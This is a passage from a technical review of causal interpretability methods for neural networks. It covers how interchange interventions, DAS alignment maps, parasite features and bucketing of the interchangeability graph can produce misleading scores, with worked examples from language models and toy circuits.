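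A backup that does nothing while the main heads work looks like an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each candidate twice, with and without the main heads present, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows when the main heads are gone. They score the ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for removing heads one at a time from the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, recovery of the backups fell to 0.40. When they removed the main heads but froze the recovered backups at their ordinary outputs, the margin dropped sharply.

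One might expect an interchange intervention to avoid this problem, because it inserts a normal value instead of deleting the component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a reason to doubt that. They argue that compensating components already push against the signal in the intact network, and push less as it weakens. They set an important neuron to a series of values on a scale λ, where +1 is its base value, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the source value. A later component's contribution to the original answer then follows a line:

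contribution = own + γ · λ

If γ is negative, the component counteracts the exchange's effect. For example, with own = 0 and γ = −1, it contributes −1 in the base run and +1 after a full exchange, so it cancels 2 units of that effect.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components in four language models. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at values in between fairly well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.65 to 0.91 across the models. On GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. This fits poorly with the idea that backups simply switch on when needed, though it leaves three heads unexplained.

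Their results also show that a test that counts flipped answers can miss an important site. In Gemma-2-9B, they exchanged two neurons that help the model judge statements true or false. The combined margin for a true and a false statement fell from 9.50 to 4.38. More than half of the effect went through these two neurons, yet the average margin still favoured the original answers, so an IIA for them would probably be low. Counterweights and other routes to the output could both contribute to the remaining margin.

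### Activations the network never produces

An exchange combines parts of two runs, so it may create a state that no input produces, as in the leaky conjunction network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, and two runs have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from the first run and the second coordinate from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. This can happen with nearly any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

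Grant and colleagues also compared natural and altered activations in real models, using the distance between two sets of natural activations as a baseline. For all three methods they tested, including Boundless DAS, the altered activations were farther from the natural ones than this baseline. Such a shift is harmless if the directions involved don't affect later layers. Otherwise, it can cause a false failure by putting the network into a state it never learned to handle. It can also cause a false success, in which the network reaches the right answer by a route it never normally uses. In one of their small examples, adding the average difference between two classes changes the answer as intended, but for one input the change depends entirely on a unit that is inactive on every natural input.

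Adding a penalty to the DAS loss can keep exchanges closer to natural states. The penalty measures the distance between the activation after an exchange and the average activation on real inputs where the variables already have the values that the exchange should produce. In a reproduction of the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty reduced the shift away from natural states without lowering IIA. A smaller shift makes hidden routes less likely but does not rule them out.

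Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can identify false successes. They gave four language models extra pathways that stay inactive on all ordinary test prompts, so they knew which successful interventions depended on those pathways. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of distance at the intervention site did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. A better check reruns the intervention while limiting every later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the margin collapses, the success depended on unusual activity. The check's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed single neurons outside their usual range, but fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

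This matters when a wider search turns a failure into a success. In the same pronoun task, when DAS was trained on models with the more visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes worked mainly through those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons with activations outside their usual range. The problem may therefore be uncommon in practice, but the check would have missed unusual combinations of activations that were each within range.

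### The carry study in Olmo-3

All of these problems make Dalton's (2026) study, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, difficult to interpret. Dalton looked for carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a language model whose developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. A carry is the 1 that passes to the next column when a column's digits add up to 10 or more. Dalton compared the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the final checkpoint (Full), which had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning.

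Simple linear probes could partly recover the carries. At the end of the prompt, their accuracy in predicting the carry entering a column was 71% for SFT and 74% for Full, against 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, accuracy was only 57% and 61%. Dalton then shifted activations along the probe's direction to reverse the carry. This had essentially no effect on the model's preference for the predicted answer, compared with shifts of the same size in random directions.

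For the DAS experiment, Dalton chose pairs of four-digit problems in which reversing one carry should change one digit of the answer and leave the rest alone. The search used 1,024 training pairs and 256 tuning pairs. It covered layers 7, 15, 23 and 31 at two positions, one after the preceding column's calculation and one before the target column's. For both checkpoints it selected layer 7, just before the target column. On 64 held-out pairs, the results were:

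| Measure | SFT | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions exchanged, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Exact predicted answer on tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Exact predicted answer on held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |

Every pair is informative, so an exchange with no effect would score 0%. Full scored higher, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 23%, but this is far too low to show control of the carry. For SFT, the exchange damaged other digits much more often than it changed the target digit.

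Dalton also tried direct patching, which copies complete activations and needs no training. Dalton compared 31 layer boundaries and three lengths of text on 16 problems, then copied the activations of the eight tokens before the target column at layer 27. On 64 new pairs, this never produced the complete predicted answer. In a smaller exploratory test on 15 pairs with natural reasoning, patching at layers 27 and 28 did favour the predicted digit, by 0.21 to 0.38 nats on average. That multiplies the digit's odds by about 1.2 to 1.5, which would seldom change an answer.

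Dalton suggests that the carry may be distributed or non-linear, but says the results cannot distinguish these explanations from poorly chosen locations, poor optimisation or a wrong assumption about carries. This caution is justified because the DAS search covered only four of the 32 layers, and either a missing variable or failed optimisation could explain its low score on the tuning pairs. Patching avoids the optimisation problem, but a copy of the carry elsewhere in the text could still restore the original answer. Alternatively, the model might have no carry variable and reach the right digits by heuristics.

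Another experiment in the study makes redundancy plausible. Dalton blocked the model's attention to the written statement that applies a carry, which disrupted the answer about as often as blocking a random statement did. Blocking the preceding statement too, where the model had usually worked out the carry, disrupted Full more than blocking a random pair did. It also affected other digits, so losing the carry may not fully explain the disruption.

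### Positive controls

A positive control tests the search on a network known to contain the variable. If the search fails there too, its failure on the original network is little evidence that the variable is absent.

Chang and colleagues provide something close to this for carries. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, to add two 4-bit numbers from the lowest bit upward. DAS found the carries with an IIA of 0.991, so it can find carries in at least one network. PLOT restricted to groups of neurons reached only 0.77 to 0.79 on the same network, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that the hypothesis is partly wrong. But this network has only a 16-dimensional state and four steps to search, so the success of DAS there does not show that Dalton's search would find a carry among 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers.

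Interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues used to repair the leaky conjunction network, can provide a closer match. They prove that if the training loss reaches zero, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. In one of their tasks, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the others to report. A researcher could train a network to hold each digit's identity at a chosen site, then run the usual search without using that location to see whether the search finds the site. For Olmo-3, the equivalent would be to train a copy of the model to use a carry at a known site, then repeat Dalton's search with the same layers, number of pairs and random starts.

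A compiler can also build the control network. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) uses Tracr, which turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program ranks each of three tokens by counting how many of the others are smaller. The researcher knows the right alignment because the weights come from the program.

Both kinds of control can be too easy. A compiled network may keep its variables much tidier than an ordinary trained one, and training a variable into one site does not test whether a search can find a variable that is stored in two copies or encoded non-linearly. Mueller recommends building toy models with redundant and backup causes for such tests.

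The control's success rate determines how much a failure should count. Suppose the variable has a 50% chance of being present, and the search wrongly reports finding it in 5% of networks that lack it. If the search finds the variable in 90% of control networks, a failure on the original network lowers the probability that it is present to about 10% (0.10/(0.10 + 0.95)). If the search succeeds in only 40% of the controls, the probability falls only to 39%. Both figures assume that the control networks are about as hard to search as the original.

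## When a flexible alignment map creates the score

When a rotation gives an IIA of 70%, a researcher can try a more powerful alignment map, and the score will often rise. It may rise because the network uses a non-linear encoding, like the two digits packed into one number. But it may also rise because the map itself is computing the algorithm, in which case the higher score is not evidence about the network.

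### A circuit that never uses the variable

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit small enough to show how this happens. The task and algorithm are the same as in the first DAS experiments. The task is hierarchical equality, which involves two pairs of objects. In the algorithm, B1 is 1 if the first pair matches, B2 is 1 if the second pair matches, and the output is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal.

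In the circuit, by contrast, unit D2 computes the final answer from all four objects in one step, and the output copies D2. Another unit, D1, is 1 if the first pair matches, but no later part of the circuit uses it.

An invertible map can still find the algorithm here. It takes B1 from D1, and sets B2 to 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and to 0 if they differ. Suppose that only the first pair matches in the base input, and that the first pair does not match in the source input. Exchanging B1 then gives:

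| | B1 | B2 | D1 | D2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the exchange | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm predicts 1, because B1 and B2 are now equal, so the test passes. All the other tests pass too, so IIA is 100%. Yet D1 has no effect on the output. The exchange works because the map has to change D2, which holds the answer, to keep B2 at 0 while B1 changes. No linear map of D1 and D2 could pass all the tests, since the same change in D1 has to raise D2 for some base inputs and lower it for others.

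Geiger, Harding and Icard use the example to ask whether such a circuit implements the algorithm. On their account, whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which maps are allowed. This circuit implements the algorithm if the map above is allowed, but not if only linear maps are.

### Why any network can match any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that, without a limit on the map, the same thing can happen in almost any network. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

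- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer still contains full information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each high-level variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with a coordinate to spare in every layer.
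- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption, which sounds the most demanding, holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that a site in the network that adds three numbers carries S, the sum of the first two. The base (1, 3, 5) is number 17 on the list of inputs, and the source (4, 5, 6) is number 42.

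1. The map gives each input its own number in every coordinate. With one coordinate for S and one to spare, the base activations become (17, 17) and the source activations become (42, 42).
2. Exchanging the first coordinate gives (42, 17). No input produces this pair, so the map is free to turn it back into any activations that no input uses.
3. The pair identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out the algorithm's prediction of 9 + 5 = 14.
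4. Some pattern of activations makes the network output 14. Tiny changes to that pattern leave the answer the same, so there are infinitely many such patterns, far more than the inputs can use up. The map turns (42, 17) into an unused one.

The network then outputs 14 and passes the test. If the hypothesis were instead that the site carries the sum of the last two numbers, the predicted output would be 1 + 11 = 12, and the map could turn (42, 17) into a pattern that gives 12. Both hypotheses can get 100% on the same network because the map is a lookup table and the later layers only turn its entries into answers.

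The last assumption is needed because the map can't correct a run without an exchange. In such a run, applying the map and then its inverse leaves the activations unchanged, so the network's own answer must already be right. But IIA is measured almost entirely on runs with an exchange, so a network that fails the task can still get a high score.

Philosophers call this kind of problem a triviality argument. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued against theories on which a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping connects their states. A common response was to require that the mapping also respect causes and counterfactuals. Interchange interventions test whether a mapping meets this requirement, but the theorem shows that meeting it is not enough if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex.

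### High scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps to see whether the problem arises in practice. For hierarchical equality, they used a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, which solved the task with over 99% accuracy. They compared exchanges of single neurons, linear maps like those DAS uses, and a reversible neural network, which is a non-linear map that can always be run backwards.

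IIA for the hypothesis with both B1 and B2 fell substantially at the third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect at every layer with the reversible network. The apparent finding that the network being studied computes the two variables early and has merged them by the third layer therefore depended on the choice of map. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA, compared with about 50% for guessing, at the first layer of a network with random weights that had learned nothing about the task.

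For one hypothesis, that the network carries a copy of the first object, IIA stayed around 50% with every map. The reversible network was probably too small to build the required lookup table, so this result is probably not a counterexample to the theorem. Its accuracy on its own training examples was over 99% when there were 1,000 of them, but never above 55% when there were 1.28 million. The information about the first object was apparently still present, since no two of 1.28 million sampled inputs gave the same activations. A low score with a flexible map can therefore reflect the map's size and training as well as the network.

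The second task was indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The hypothesized algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving something is named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task.

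Before any training, models of all four sizes aligned perfectly with the algorithm when the map was non-linear. The two small models can't do the task even after training, but they still aligned with the algorithm, though less accurately than before. The researchers suggest that late in training these models' activations vary along fewer directions, which makes it harder to extract the relevant information with the map. If so, the alignment got worse because of a change that has little to do with the algorithm.

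The largest model's IIA during training depended heavily on the alignment map. The model began to solve the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer reversible map gave nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the one before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

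Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear maps captured something real about the model, but they say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the linear maps sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so these maps may have learned part of the task too.

Linear maps can at least distinguish some hypotheses that ordinary testing cannot. In another experiment, the network had to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)". With linear maps, an algorithm with Q and "P or R" as its variables scored higher than one with "P and Q" and "Q and R". The second algorithm's score approached 50% in later layers.

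Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, the test provides no information about the network. There is no principled way to choose a limit between these two extremes.

### Generalisation as a reply

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Constructing the map in the proof requires complete knowledge of the network and its activations, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting.

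Their experiments show that the type of new input matters. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences, and the maps for untrained models passed. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, which showed that its earlier success was false. For the trained version, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map still did reasonably well.

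Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that questions about implementation are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. They think the choice of which class of maps to allow should depend on what the explanation is for. One practical argument for linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear function can extract. As of 2025, they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, though they knew of such cases in small networks, including the onion representations.

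*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear alignment map can be unsafe even when it does well on a held-out test.

### The dispute over dormant directions

The argument that linear maps can mislead began in 2023, when Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described what they called an interpretability illusion. The illusion requires two directions in activation space. One separates the inputs by the variable's value, but later layers don't use it. The other is dormant, meaning that the activation along it stays the same on all ordinary inputs, but changing that activation would change the output.

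Suppose the first coordinate is the ignored direction and the second is the dormant one. The base activations are (−1, 0) and the source activations are (1, 0). DAS might learn the diagonal between the two coordinates. An exchange along that diagonal averages the two differences, source minus base, to get (2 + 0)/2 = 1, and adds this to both coordinates. The base becomes (0, 1). Its dormant coordinate has moved from 0 to 1, so the output changes as if the network used the variable.

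Makelov and colleagues considered such results unfaithful because they depend on a direction that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this alone does not make an exchange wrong. A network may write a variable along a direction that only partly overlaps with what later layers read. For example, the activations might be (−1, −1) for one value and (1, 1) for the other, while later layers read only the second coordinate. The diagonal is then the right direction, and exchanging it turns (−1, −1) into (1, 1), which is a state the network reaches by itself. Half of the change is in a coordinate that later layers ignore, but this does no harm. (Atticus Geiger was a co-author of both papers, so the two sides were not entirely separate camps.)

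The reply is right that an ignored direction does not by itself show that an exchange is flawed. The two examples differ in whether the network itself connects the variable to the direction that changes the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues centre their definition on this connection.

### Parasite features

Their example is a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They imagine adding a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. The hypothesis under test is the nonsensical claim that "the man next to the counter" should lead to "is" and "the woman next to the counter" to "are".

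An alignment map can still make this hypothesis pass. Suppose the first coordinate is the gender neuron and the second is the direction that controls the verb, with −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. The man's run gives (−1, −0.5) and the woman's gives (1, −0.5), since both subjects are singular. Replacing the man's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the woman's adds 1 to both of his coordinates, which gives (0, 0.5). The model now prefers "are". Unlike a dormant direction, the verb direction is active in ordinary sentences, and 0.5 is its normal value for a plural subject, so a check for activations outside their usual range might find nothing wrong.

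Under the general definition, a parasite feature also combines two directions. A discriminative direction separates the inputs by some property, and a steering direction changes the output predictably when activations move along it. The combination makes the network appear to implement a high-level variable, although the two directions are causally independent in the network's normal operation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues do not define independence formally, but they suggest that it generally holds if the directions concern unrelated properties, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, or if moving along one does not affect what the other does. In harder cases, someone has to judge whether the directions are related.

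General linear maps make parasites easier to find than rotations do. When a linear map exchanges one coordinate, the new activations are

new = b + [r · (s − b)] w

where b and s are the base and source activations. The map reads the difference between them along r and writes it along w. For a rotation, r and w have to be the same. Other invertible linear maps can read along one direction and write mostly along another, and can amplify the difference on the way.

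Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a parasite exists whenever

gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 · δ_disc)

One class of inputs lies above +δ_disc on the discriminative direction and the other lies below −δ_disc, and "spread" is the largest difference within a class. The output takes one value above +δ_steer on the steering direction and the other below −δ_steer. "Max" is the largest distance of ordinary activations from zero on the steering direction, and "gap" is their smallest distance from a threshold.

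Suppose δ_disc is 1, the spread is 0.2, δ_steer is 1, and ordinary activations lie between 2 and 3 from zero on the steering direction. The gap is 1 and the max is 3, so the condition is 5 > 2. If the source comes from the other class, a map that amplifies the difference threefold moves the activations by more than 6, and moving from the far end of one side past the threshold on the other takes only 4. If the source comes from the same class, the map moves them by at most 0.6, which is too little to cross a threshold. Any amplification between 2 and 5 would work.

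They prove a similar theorem for rotations, which cannot amplify. The theorem requires δ_disc to be greater than max plus δ_steer, or 4 in this example, so it would not apply here. It does apply to the gender neuron, where the two classes are far apart compared with the distance between singular and plural.

### Gender, carries and breakfast

Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for parasites in real models using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates the activations, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates. They exchanged one of those two coordinates and compared the results with those of a plain rotation.

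The researchers first tested the nonsense hypothesis about gender and verbs on Pythia-1B, with 400 training pairs and 50 test pairs. The more flexible map controlled the verb better than the rotation. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best exchange with the flexible map made the target verb form about 17 times as likely relative to the original one, compared with about 8 times for the rotation. But in GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did as well as the flexible map, with a factor of about 13. They leave open whether the rotation found a parasite there. Since no competent model should implement this hypothesis, the result is a good reason to check rotations too.

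Nobody would seriously propose that hypothesis, so its success misleads no one. Their other main test concerns the carry in two-digit addition, which the *MIB* benchmark proposes as a real variable. Adding 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so replacing the first problem's carry with the second's should change 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations had failed to find the carry in it. The slightly more flexible map succeeded. A researcher whose earlier searches for the carry had failed, as Dalton's had, might well have stopped there and reported a discovery.

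Three further checks suggest that the map had found a parasite:

- **Moving activations across the plane.** The researchers took the two coordinates from the linear map and moved test problems to points all over that plane. Problems with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the output changed by +10 or −10 along the other. In a comparison with real number agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced their own verb forms.
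- **Removing the plane.** Without these two dimensions, the model's accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and 99.12% on average after removing random planes. The model hardly needs them for addition, although other components might have compensated for the loss.
- **Changing the prediction.** They trained the map again with the same carry information, but now a change in the carry was supposed to change the answer by 1, or 2, or any other number up to 9. Every version reached at least 96.6% accuracy.

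The last check is the most damaging to the carry hypothesis as tested. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 when a carry appears, yet the map could produce this effect about as easily as any other. The success with 10 therefore gives little reason to think that the model adds 10 in this way. The model could still have a carry variable that it stores non-linearly or in another place.

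Another experiment shows that a held-out test can miss a spurious alignment. The model read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and then judged whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The hypothesis was that the model treats entertainment as positive and food as negative, whatever the adjectives. When the researchers tested the alignment on nouns and adjectives not used in training, exchanging the topic still made the target sentiment 37 times as likely relative to the other one, on average. The held-out words did not expose this alignment the way held-out names had exposed the lookup tables in untrained models, because it relies on general directions for topic and sentiment that also work for new words.

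### Controls for a stronger map

Researchers who trained probes faced a similar problem years earlier, because a complex probe can memorise an answer that the network never computes. Sutter and colleagues point out that probing researchers never settled how to balance a probe's accuracy against its complexity. But several controls from probing can also be used with interchange interventions, and the experiments above provide others.

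An untrained control repeats the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights, using the same type of map and the same training pairs. A high score means the map can learn the task from whatever information about the input survives in the random network. This control is good at exposing lookup tables, but it may miss parasites because they can depend on discriminative and steering directions that the network learns in training.

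One can test for parasites in the trained network itself by applying the map to a nonsense hypothesis. This hypothesis should resemble the real one in everything except plausibility, including the number of values the variable can take and the share of informative pairs. A good example keeps the variable but has it change the answer by 7 instead of 10. Another option is to keep the effect and replace the variable, for instance by letting the parity of the first number decide whether to add 10. If the map does as well with either of these hypotheses as with the real one, its success with the real one shows little.

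Training the alignment map on scrambled labels measures how well it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang introduced this control for probes in 2019, and researchers have since applied it to interchange interventions. In the addition network, one could assign a random number to every combination of the first two inputs and train the map as if that number were S. The map can succeed only by memorising the assignments. The test pairs need to overlap with the training inputs as much as they did in the real experiment. If all the test inputs are new, even a map that can memorise a great deal will fail on random labels, and its low score will be falsely reassuring.

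Finally, the researcher should report results for several maps of increasing complexity, each with its own controls. Here is an invented example for a hypothesis with a baseline of 50%:

| Map | Real hypothesis | Untrained copy | Nonsense hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Rotation | 70% | 51% | 53% |
| Rotation and linear map | 93% | 58% | 91% |
| Eight-layer reversible network | 99% | 98% | 97% |

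The rotation's 70% is 17 points above its higher control, so it is probably not just a product of the map. The 93% is only 2 points above the nonsense hypothesis, which a researcher who had tested only an untrained copy would have missed. The reversible network fails both controls. A score of 99% with both controls near 50% would have been good evidence for a non-linear encoding. The score to explain is therefore still 70%, and the next step is to find out which inputs account for the rotation's failures.

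## Finding the inputs on which the hypothesis fails

An IIA of 70% does not show which exchanges failed. To find out, a researcher can test every pair of inputs in a sample and record each result.

Eight inputs form 28 pairs. Suppose that in one network the inputs fall into two groups of four, and exchanges succeed within each group but fail between groups. Each group contains six pairs, so 12 of the 28 pairs succeed, or 43%. In another network, the inputs correspond to the corners of a cube, and exchanges succeed only between corners joined by an edge. A cube has 12 edges, so the score is again 43%. In both networks, each input succeeds with exactly three others, so scoring each input separately would not distinguish the networks either.

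In the grouped network, the hypothesis works perfectly within each group, so the researcher can ask what the four inputs in each group have in common. In the cube network, no three inputs all succeed with one another. Random failures would be less regular than the cube's, but they would also rarely leave two groups of four within which the hypothesis works perfectly.

Failures in real networks sometimes cluster. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso that the known mechanism for completing the sentence about Mary and John fails systematically on certain types of ordinary input.

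### The largest set of inputs without a failure

Some of the first interchange experiments looked for such groups. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tested BERT on 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" implies "The three children are not holding flowers". Without "not", the second sentence implies the first. Their high-level model has one variable for the relation between the two words, and the model reverses this relation if the sentences contain "not".

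They partly tested 36 sites and picked the most promising one. They then ran about 7 million exchanges there, one for every ordered pair of inputs, and drew a graph with the inputs as points. A line joined two inputs if the exchanges in both directions gave the predicted output. The hypothesis therefore holds for every exchange within a clique, which is a group of inputs that are all joined to one another.

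The search found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 inputs, far larger than chance would produce. Together they cover only 9% of the inputs. The largest clique involves only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset (words like "flowers"), so its inputs seem to be related in meaning rather than a random sample.

Geiger and colleagues also required each clique to contain at least one informative pair. Otherwise, a clique could consist of inputs that all have the same value of the variable, and even a site with no effect would pass.

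In their 2021 study of BERT, Geiger and colleagues scored each site by the size of the largest such clique among 1,000 correctly answered inputs. They did not expect it to cover all the inputs, because training is approximate and even their best network made mistakes.

A single failing pair is enough to stop a group of inputs from being a clique. If each of 100 inputs fails with exactly one other input, only 50 of the 4,950 pairs fail, or about 1%. But a clique can include only one input from each failing pair, so even the largest clique has 50 inputs and leaves out the other half.

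### From cliques to buckets

Li and colleagues went back to the graph but allowed a few failures. Their method works as follows:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Choose a high-level variable and find a candidate site for it, for example with DAS or by copying whole activation vectors.
3. Exchange the site between every pair of inputs, in both directions. Join two inputs if both exchanges give the predicted output. The result is called the interchangeability graph.
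4. Look for a bucket, a group in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. The search starts from one of the ten inputs with the most links. It keeps adding whichever input leaves the share of joined pairs highest, and stops when any addition would bring it below 98%. After trying all ten starting points, it keeps the largest group.
5. Remove that bucket and search the remaining inputs again, up to a chosen number of buckets. Whatever is left forms an "other" bucket.
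6. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

The share of joined pairs is called the density, and it is usually lower than IIA because both directions have to succeed. If each direction succeeds 90% of the time independently, the density is 81%. If the high-level model has several variables, a pair has to pass in both directions for all of them. With four variables, that makes eight exchanges, and if each succeeds 95% of the time independently, the density falls to about 66% (0.95⁸).

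With a threshold of 98%, the 100 inputs in the example above stay together, because their density is 99%. But the threshold is stricter for small groups than for large ones. One failed pair among ten inputs lowers the density to 97.8%, while a perfect bucket of 99 inputs could admit a new input that fails with every one of them, since 4,851 of the 4,950 pairs would still be joined. The search adds better candidates first, so this could only happen near the end, but it is still a reason to check how often each member of a bucket succeeds with the others.

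The classifier tests whether the boundary between buckets also applies to inputs outside the sample. It can use features that people have labelled, such as a word's position, or features from inside the network. Li and colleagues get the latter from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The classifier's accuracy should be compared with that of always guessing the largest bucket, which is 80% if that bucket contains 80% of the inputs.

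### A missing variable in the logic task

In Li and colleagues' logic task, the answer is "(A and B) or C", where each letter is a condition on the input. At the early site where the hypothesis with only the final answer scored 0.78, the graph split the inputs into those where A and B both hold and those where at least one doesn't. Exchanges mostly succeeded within each group but succeeded much less often between groups.

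A site that carries only C would produce this pattern. Each condition holds half the time, so A and B both hold in a quarter of the inputs. If an exchange copies only C, the expected results are:

| "A and B" is true in | Share of exchanges | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 56.25% | 100% |
| Both inputs | 6.25% | 100% |
| Only one input | 37.5% | 50% |

In the last row, the exchange passes if C is true in the source, because the answer is then true either way. If C is false, the network's answer depends on "A and B" in the base, while the answer predicted by the hypothesis depends on the source, so the exchange fails. The expected IIA is 81%, close to the measured 78%.

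The bucket where A and B both hold gives weaker evidence than the other. The answer there is always true, so no exchange inside the bucket should change it, and a site with no effect would pass too. In the other bucket the answer equals C, and about half of the exchanges should change it. Unlike the earlier clique searches, Li and colleagues' search does not require informative pairs, so a researcher using it should count them in each bucket.

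Li and colleagues next gave "A and B" its own variable. DAS found one site that carries it almost perfectly and an earlier site that carries it only in part. Bucketing at the earlier site again gave two groups, and A was false throughout one of them. They concluded that "A and B" should be split into A and B. The group where A is false is weak evidence by itself, because "A and B" is also false throughout it, so no exchange within the group should change the answer. A separate search that located A at the earlier site is better evidence.

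The researchers started with a one-variable hypothesis and arrived at the full formula, "(A and B) or C". Ordinary testing could not have distinguished it from "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same answers on every input. However, they had designed the task and knew which conditions to look for in the buckets. Someone without that knowledge would have to recognise "A and B" from a list of inputs, which could be much harder in a natural task.

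### Positions in a list

The second experiment used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a language model not trained specially for the task. Each prompt has ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The hypothesis is that the model finds the position of the right statement in the list and then retrieves the name at that position. If so, an exchange should make it answer with the name at the source's position.

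In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already found that this works well only near the ends of a list. In the middle of a list of 20 statements, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and they concluded that the model combines three mechanisms. They saw the drop in the middle by plotting the results separately for each position, which a researcher would do only if they already suspected that position matters.

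Li and colleagues tested whether the graph would show the same pattern without that step. They exchanged the whole activation vector at layer 15 among 512 correctly answered prompts, which form about 131,000 pairs. The graph's density was 24%, which puts the overall IIA between 24% and 62%, depending on how often the exchange succeeded in only one direction. The bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and most of the remaining inputs were questions about the six in between.

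They then tried two ways of predicting which new inputs would belong to the bucket:

| Classifier uses | IIA in the predicted bucket | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the statement | 90% | 81% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 98% | 97% |

Most of the successes in this bucket must come from informative pairs. If questions about the four positions are equally common, three-quarters of the exchanges are between different positions and should change the answer. Even if all the other exchanges passed, about 87% of these would have to pass for the total to reach 90%.

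The internal features pick out a cleaner group than position does, so something besides position probably affects whether an exchange works. But a classifier can also get a cleaner group by selecting only the safest inputs, so a fair comparison must also include the size of each group. An advantage of the position rule is that a person can read it and check it against new prompts.

### Languages and cities

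The third experiment shows how a bucket that looks clean can mislead. It uses *RAVEL*, a benchmark that Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built to test whether researchers can change one fact about an entity in a model without changing the others. The city's country, continent and language in the earlier questions are facts of this kind.

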